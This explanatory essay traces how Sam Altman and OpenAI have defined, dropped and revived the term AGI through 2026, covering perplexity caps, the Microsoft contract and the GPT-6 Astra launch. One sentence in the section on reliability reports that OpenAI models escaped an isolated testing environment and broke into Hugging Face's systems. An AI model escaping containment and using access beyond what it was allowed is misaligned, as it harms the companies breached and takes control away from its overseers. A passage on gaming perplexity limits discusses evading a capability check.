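$$L = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \log p(x_i \mid x_1,\dots,x_{i-1}), \qquad \text{perplexity} = e^{L}$$

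*L* is the loss, or log-perplexity, and lower is better. A model that always gave the correct next piece of text a probability of one half would have a perplexity of 2. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI put the loss at about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, about 0.91 for GPT-4, and about 0.76 for the model that began producing groundbreaking mathematics.

These figures form a curve of the kind Altman had in mind, and drawing it doesn't require a definition of AGI. But an observer in 2023 could not have predicted from the number 0.76 that important theorems would start to appear at that point. Researchers learned that by looking at what the model could do.

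Altman and Greg Brockman took up the measure on 30 November 2026 in OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, where they called for limits on "how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people". Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that they want the limits to loosen as safety methods improve and human abilities grow, and want developers to show that they have adequate safeguards before passing each limit. They called perplexity their "closest approximation of model IQ". They didn't say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance or what would happen to a laboratory that broke the rules.

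The proposal brings back the difficulty that the curve was supposed to avoid, because somebody has to decide where to set the limits. Altman and Brockman also want the limits to be relative to people, and a perplexity score alone doesn't compare a model with people.

Jared Kaplan, chief science officer of OpenAI's rival Anthropic, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published Anthropic's own curve, offered to collaborate, and called loss an excellent research tool, but he thought it had drawbacks as the basis for a limit. Loss describes a model before reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model practises tasks such as solving science problems and writing code. According to *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026), Kaplan worried that a limit would give laboratories a reason to get more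 out of reinforcement learning, and that they could use the waiting time to find better ways to train models.

The later stage can make a large difference. Lorica notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, largely because of reinforcement learning. In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov studied models whose developers publish the trained parameters. Among those of equal perplexity, scores on a capability index rose about half as fast as they did among the best models overall. If the same held for the leading laboratories, which Ivanov considers far from certain, a cap on perplexity would at most halve the speed of progress.

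Developers could also game the measure by building a very able model that predicts text poorly. Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, suggest that one could surely build an extremely capable model that never used the letter Z. It would predict ordinary text poorly because that text contains Zs, so its perplexity would understate its abilities. Even without cheating, *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong* (2026) shows mathematically that a more accurate model can get a worse score if its confidence has risen more than its accuracy justifies.

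Larsen and colleagues still think a perplexity limit would be better than nothing, and Pachocki proposed combining it with "other measurements" from the start. Those measurements would have to include tests of what models can do, and someone would have to choose the tasks and the pass mark, which Morris and colleagues left undecided in 2023.

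## How have Altman and OpenAI used the term since?

Altman made a fuller case against the term in March 2024, four months after Hard Fork, when he returned to Fridman's podcast. Fridman asked when humanity would build AGI. According to the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Sam Altman*, Altman replied that he used to love speculating about this, but had come to think the question was "very poorly formed" because people use "extremely different definitions". He thought it made more sense to ask when systems would be able to do "capability X or Y or Z". On Hard Fork, Roose, not Altman, had made the argument about definitions, and Altman had proposed capability thresholds only as a trigger for regulation.

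A forecast that names a specific capability is easier to check than one about AGI. For example, "An AI will do a small company's accounts unaided by 2027" could turn out to be false. But Altman named no specific capability, and his prediction was vaguer than most definitions of AGI. He said that by the end of the decade, and possibly somewhat sooner, there would be "quite capable systems" that would seem remarkable to people in 2024.

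He became more specific when Fridman said that many experts in the 1990s would have considered GPT-3.5, the model behind the first ChatGPT, to be AGI. Altman answered that GPT-3.5 hadn't changed the world, and that a major transition was, for him, "part of what AGI implies". He asked whether the global economy felt materially different since the launch of GPT-4, and Fridman said it didn't. Altman was judging AGI by its effects, whereas the Charter defines it by a machine's performance. A machine that could do every job would fail Altman's test while its developer kept it in a laboratory or businesses were slow to buy it.

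Altman also gave Fridman a milder version of the scientific-discovery test. He said it would be a huge deal if a system could "significantly increase the rate of scientific discovery", though he wasn't sure this was the right definition of AGI. On Hard Fork he had seemed to require original ideas, but a tool could speed up discovery without having any. He didn't expect the first AGI to be able to tell him even whether a single theory of all physics exists.

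### Sooner, but less important

In December 2024, Altman guessed that OpenAI would reach AGI sooner than most people expected and that "it will matter much less". The journalist Alex Heath, in *Sam Altman lowers the bar for AGI*, contrasted this with OpenAI's claim nearly two years earlier that AGI could "elevate humanity". Altman had already said on Hard Fork that AGI would matter less than we think, so the expectation wasn't new. But it is hard to reconcile with the standard he gave Fridman in March, by which a system that changed very little would not be AGI. He could reply that most people expect AGI to transform everything overnight, and that a much smaller change could still be a major transition. Heath's headline is still fair, because a company can reach AGI sooner if the standard for it requires a smaller change.

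In January 2025, Altman told Bloomberg that AGI had become "a very sloppy term". The same month, according to Fortune (2025), he wrote on his blog that he was confident OpenAI knew "how to build AGI as we have traditionally understood it". The two statements are compatible if he meant that the term had once been clear. But OpenAI had published several definitions by then, and he didn't say which was the traditional one. Later that month, he tried to lower expectations after a post by the AI writer Gwern Branwen fuelled rumours that OpenAI had already secretly made the breakthrough.

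Altman was more careful with the term when OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025. The Star's *OpenAI releases ChatGPT-5 as AI race accelerates* (2025) quotes him as calling GPT-5 "clearly a model that is generally intelligent" but not yet AGI, because it didn't keep learning from new things it found after its release, as he felt an AGI should. Hendrycks and colleagues found the same gap two months later, when they gave GPT-5 a score of zero for storing long-term memories.

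Yet when CNBC asked him about GPT-5 and AGI that same week, he said that AGI was "not a super useful term", according to Newsio's *Sam Altman now says AGI, or human-level AI* (2025). Goldman (2025), in *AGI talk is out in Silicon Valley’s latest vibe shift*, contrasted this with his confidence in January and described a wider move away from AGI talk among technology companies.

For a while Altman talked more about capabilities. In September 2025 he said he expected that by 2030 there would be "extraordinarily capable models that do things that we ourselves cannot do", as Quiroz-Gutierrez (2025) reported. On a livestream in October, OpenAI set two more specific goals: an AI with the abilities of a "research intern" by September 2026, and an autonomous AI researcher by early 2028. But OpenAI returned to the term AGI on the same livestream. The Decoder reported that the company now wanted to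 build a "personal AGI", an assistant for work and everyday life that would connect to ChatGPT, a web browser and future devices. Such an assistant could be very useful without outperforming humans at most economically valuable work.

### The end of the AGI clause

OpenAI and Microsoft stopped relying on the term in two steps. Under the agreement OpenAI described in 2023, its board could decide by itself that a system was AGI and therefore outside Microsoft's licence. On 28 October 2025, the companies announced that a panel of independent experts would have to verify any such decision. Microsoft would also keep its rights to OpenAI's models and products, including any models that came after AGI, until 2032.

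The panel's verdict would still have ended OpenAI's revenue-share payments to Microsoft, and Microsoft's access to OpenAI's confidential research methods if that hadn't already lapsed in 2030. The panel took the decision away from a company with an interest in the answer, but the announcement didn't include a new definition of AGI, so the experts might have had to fill the gaps in the old one themselves.

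In April 2026, the companies revised the agreement again so that OpenAI's payments would run until 2030, whatever its technology could do. They had already tried the Charter's definition, reportedly a profit figure, and a panel before settling on dates. This is good evidence for a limited version of Altman's complaint, that AGI is a bad term to put in a contract.

The revision also let OpenAI say it had reached AGI without affecting Microsoft's rights. At a press briefing in September 2026, a reporter asked Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, whether the company was formally declaring AGI. Siegler reports in *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* that Brockman said the term was no longer tied to a contractual trigger and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept".

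### From "whooshed by" to "the AGI era"

By December 2025, Altman had begun to talk about AGI as something that might already have happened. That month he suggested on the Big Technology Podcast that it might have "whooshed by", Windows Central reported. OpenAI had used almost the same phrase about the Turing test a month earlier.

He went further in a 2026 Forbes profile, saying "we basically have built AGI, or very close to it". A few days later he told the magazine he had meant this as "a spiritual statement, not a literal one". Techyes' *Sam Altman kinda-sorta-almost declares AGI* quotes both remarks, along with his view that AGI would still take "a lot of medium-sized breakthroughs" but probably not a big one. In Cambridge in 2023 he thought one more breakthrough was probably necessary, so it isn't clear that he considered AGI any closer in 2026.

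Brockman was less hesitant. In April 2026 he said that OpenAI had "definitively answered" the question of how far text models could go. "It is going to go to AGI," he told Kantrowitz in *OpenAI President Greg Brockman*.

In July, Altman said that the singularity had arrived. *Sam Altman thinks the singularity is already here* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) describes the singularity as the threshold at which AI surpasses humans. AI past that threshold should also count as AGI, at least under OpenAI's looser definitions. But in August Altman still placed AGI in the future. He told Heath (2026), in the TIME profile *Inside OpenAI's Reboot*, that OpenAI would have an internal system he would call AGI by the end of 2026.

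Outsiders would struggle to check that forecast because they can't examine an internal system and the standard is whatever Altman would call AGI. As of early December 2026, he does not appear to have said that the forecast had come true.

Altman dismissed the term again at the start of September in *Sam Altman on OpenAI’s next model and the AI backlash*, an episode of Heath's Sources podcast. Information Age, the magazine of the Australian Computer Society, quotes him as calling AGI "very poorly defined" and an "irrelevant marketing term". He also said that AGI was "sort of" here, or "close, at least", and that declaring its arrival would have no significance. He said people at OpenAI talked much more about a "continuous ramp of superintelligence".

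On 3 September, two days after the episode came out, OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra. Brockman ended the press briefing by saying "Welcome to the AGI era." He personally believed that OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide whether Astra qualified, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). NDTV noted that OpenAI's documentation for the model didn't formally declare AGI.

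Brockman also told reporters that AGI had come in bits and pieces rather than in one big moment, as he had originally predicted. *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra, its most powerful model yet* (Forlini, 2026) quotes him as saying it would be "reasonable" to call Astra the first AGI. His description of gradual progress is close to Altman's view on Hard Fork that progress follows a curve with no agreed milestone on it, but Brockman was willing to pick a point on the curve.

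Whether he picked a good one depends on the definition. The Charter's test is about economically valuable work, and TechRepublic's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6 Astra as Brockman Says the ‘AGI Era’ Has Arrived* pointed out that OpenAI left one of its own benchmarks for such work out of the launch. Brockman highlighted Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3, which tests how well a system reasons about unfamiliar situations. Astra scored 99.9% with an elaborate set of supporting tools and 66% with the standard set, against 7.8% for OpenAI's previous best model. That is a large improvement, but the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the test, said it was not claiming that Astra was AGI.

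Toby Walsh, chief scientist of the University of New South Wales AI Institute, told Information Age he would eat his hat if there weren't trivial things that an eight-year-old could do and Astra couldn't. He may well be right, and one such failure would disqualify Astra under Roose's definition, which covers any cognitive task. It would hardly matter under the Charter's definition, because nobody pays for most of what an eight-year-old can do. Rebecca Johnson, an AI evaluation expert at the University of Sydney, objected to the Charter's definition, asking why economic value should set the threshold for general intelligence.

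Axios' *Sam Altman's sobering siren* (2026) reports that at a preview of Astra for important customers, Altman said he expected it to be the first model that "actually invents new things in a way that matters", which he called "a very AGI-like thing". This is roughly the test he had set on Hard Fork, where he said a system would need to come up with new ideas before he wanted to call it AGI.

### A steady view or a convenient one?

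On a charitable reading, Altman has held much the same opinion since February 2023. He thinks that AI's abilities rise along a continuum, that "AGI" is a poor name for any one point on it, and that systems many people would call AGI are not far away. These views are consistent, because someone can dislike a term and still expect the thing it describes.

The less charitable reading is that Altman and OpenAI use the label when it attracts customers and money, and drop it when others try to judge them by it. Siegler thinks Brockman was treating AGI as the marketing term it has become, and complains that OpenAI did much to make the word so loaded. Walsh agrees with Altman that AGI is an irrelevant marketing term, but says it is "not so meaningless to OpenAI", which needs to "achieve" AGI to keep raising funds. OpenAI was preparing to go public when Brockman spoke.

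Some of the record fits this reading well. Altman used the word confidently on his blog in January 2025, but when CNBC asked him about a particular product that August, he said the term wasn't very useful. A less demanding definition of AGI could also have helped OpenAI. The Verge's *OpenAI’s Sam Altman says ‘we know how to build AGI’* suggested that playing down the old definition might get the company out of its exclusive arrangements with Microsoft sooner, though it added that the reported $100 billion profit test might prevent this.

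When OpenAI launched GPT-5, its most important product of the year, in August 2025, Altman said that it wasn't AGI and explained why. This suggests that he doesn't use the term only when it suits him, since OpenAI had a product to promote and its agreement with Microsoft still gave it a reason to declare AGI. The evidence isn't decisive, because an early declaration could have started an expensive fight with Microsoft that OpenAI might have lost.

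Altman's standard for AGI keeps changing, which is the main difficulty for the charitable reading. In 2023 he required AGI to come up with new ideas, in March 2024 to transform the world, and in August 2025 to learn continuously. Each requirement is sensible, but if he had kept to any one of them, other people could have told when he was wrong.

Both readings may be partly right. Altman's low opinion of the term looks sincere, since he has repeated it for three years, including at times when a grand claim would have served him better. OpenAI's use of the term looks more opportunistic, since its president used it to market a model the same week that Altman called it an irrelevant marketing term.

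### Two forecasts from 2023

Altman made two predictions on Hard Fork that people can now begin to check. One was that at some point, "2026, 2028, 2030, whatever", people would stop talking about whether AI was reliable. That hadn't happened by September 2026, though his range runs to 2030. In its report on the Astra launch, Axios wrote that it remained to be seen whether the model could do advanced work in the real world "without making critical errors".

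Models may still have become more reliable. People give better models harder jobs, so they can keep worrying about mistakes even as mistakes at any given job become rarer. The mistakes can also do more damage. In 2023 the usual worry was a wrong answer, which a careful lawyer could catch before using it. Astra can operate a computer by itself, so it may act on an error before anyone sees it. In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped from an isolated testing environment and broke into the systems of the AI company Hugging Face. This differs from making up a fact, but a hospital would want to rule out both. According to Axios, Amelia Glaese, a research vice president at OpenAI, told reporters at the launch that people need to be able to rely on models more as the models do more by themselves.

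The other prediction, that AGI would matter less than people think, has held up better so far. Altman based it partly on society's inertia. In August 2026 he told the podcaster David Senra that he had expected rapid disruption after GPT-4, but it hadn't come. "The economy just has so much inertia," he said, according to The Next Web's *Sam Altman says AI still has not had its iPhone moment*, and he concluded that "we've all been too ambitious on timelines". He seems to have identified the right obstacle in 2023 but underestimated it.

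Altman offered himself as an example. He has Codex, OpenAI's software agent, but still pastes text between messaging apps and scrolls through his inbox looking for the least painful message to open, because part of him feels that this is what work is. Forlini's report on Astra notes that in 2024 Anthropic released a test version of an AI that could use a computer, but two years later such systems were still not a normal part of most people's work.

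Inertia may be only part of the explanation, because Altman also told Senra that the technological pieces were all there and that the lack of an "iPhone moment" was "mostly a product failure". If people are slow to change their habits, AI's effects will probably keep arriving gradually, which Altman said he was grateful for. But if companies haven't designed the right product yet, the effects could arrive quickly once one does.
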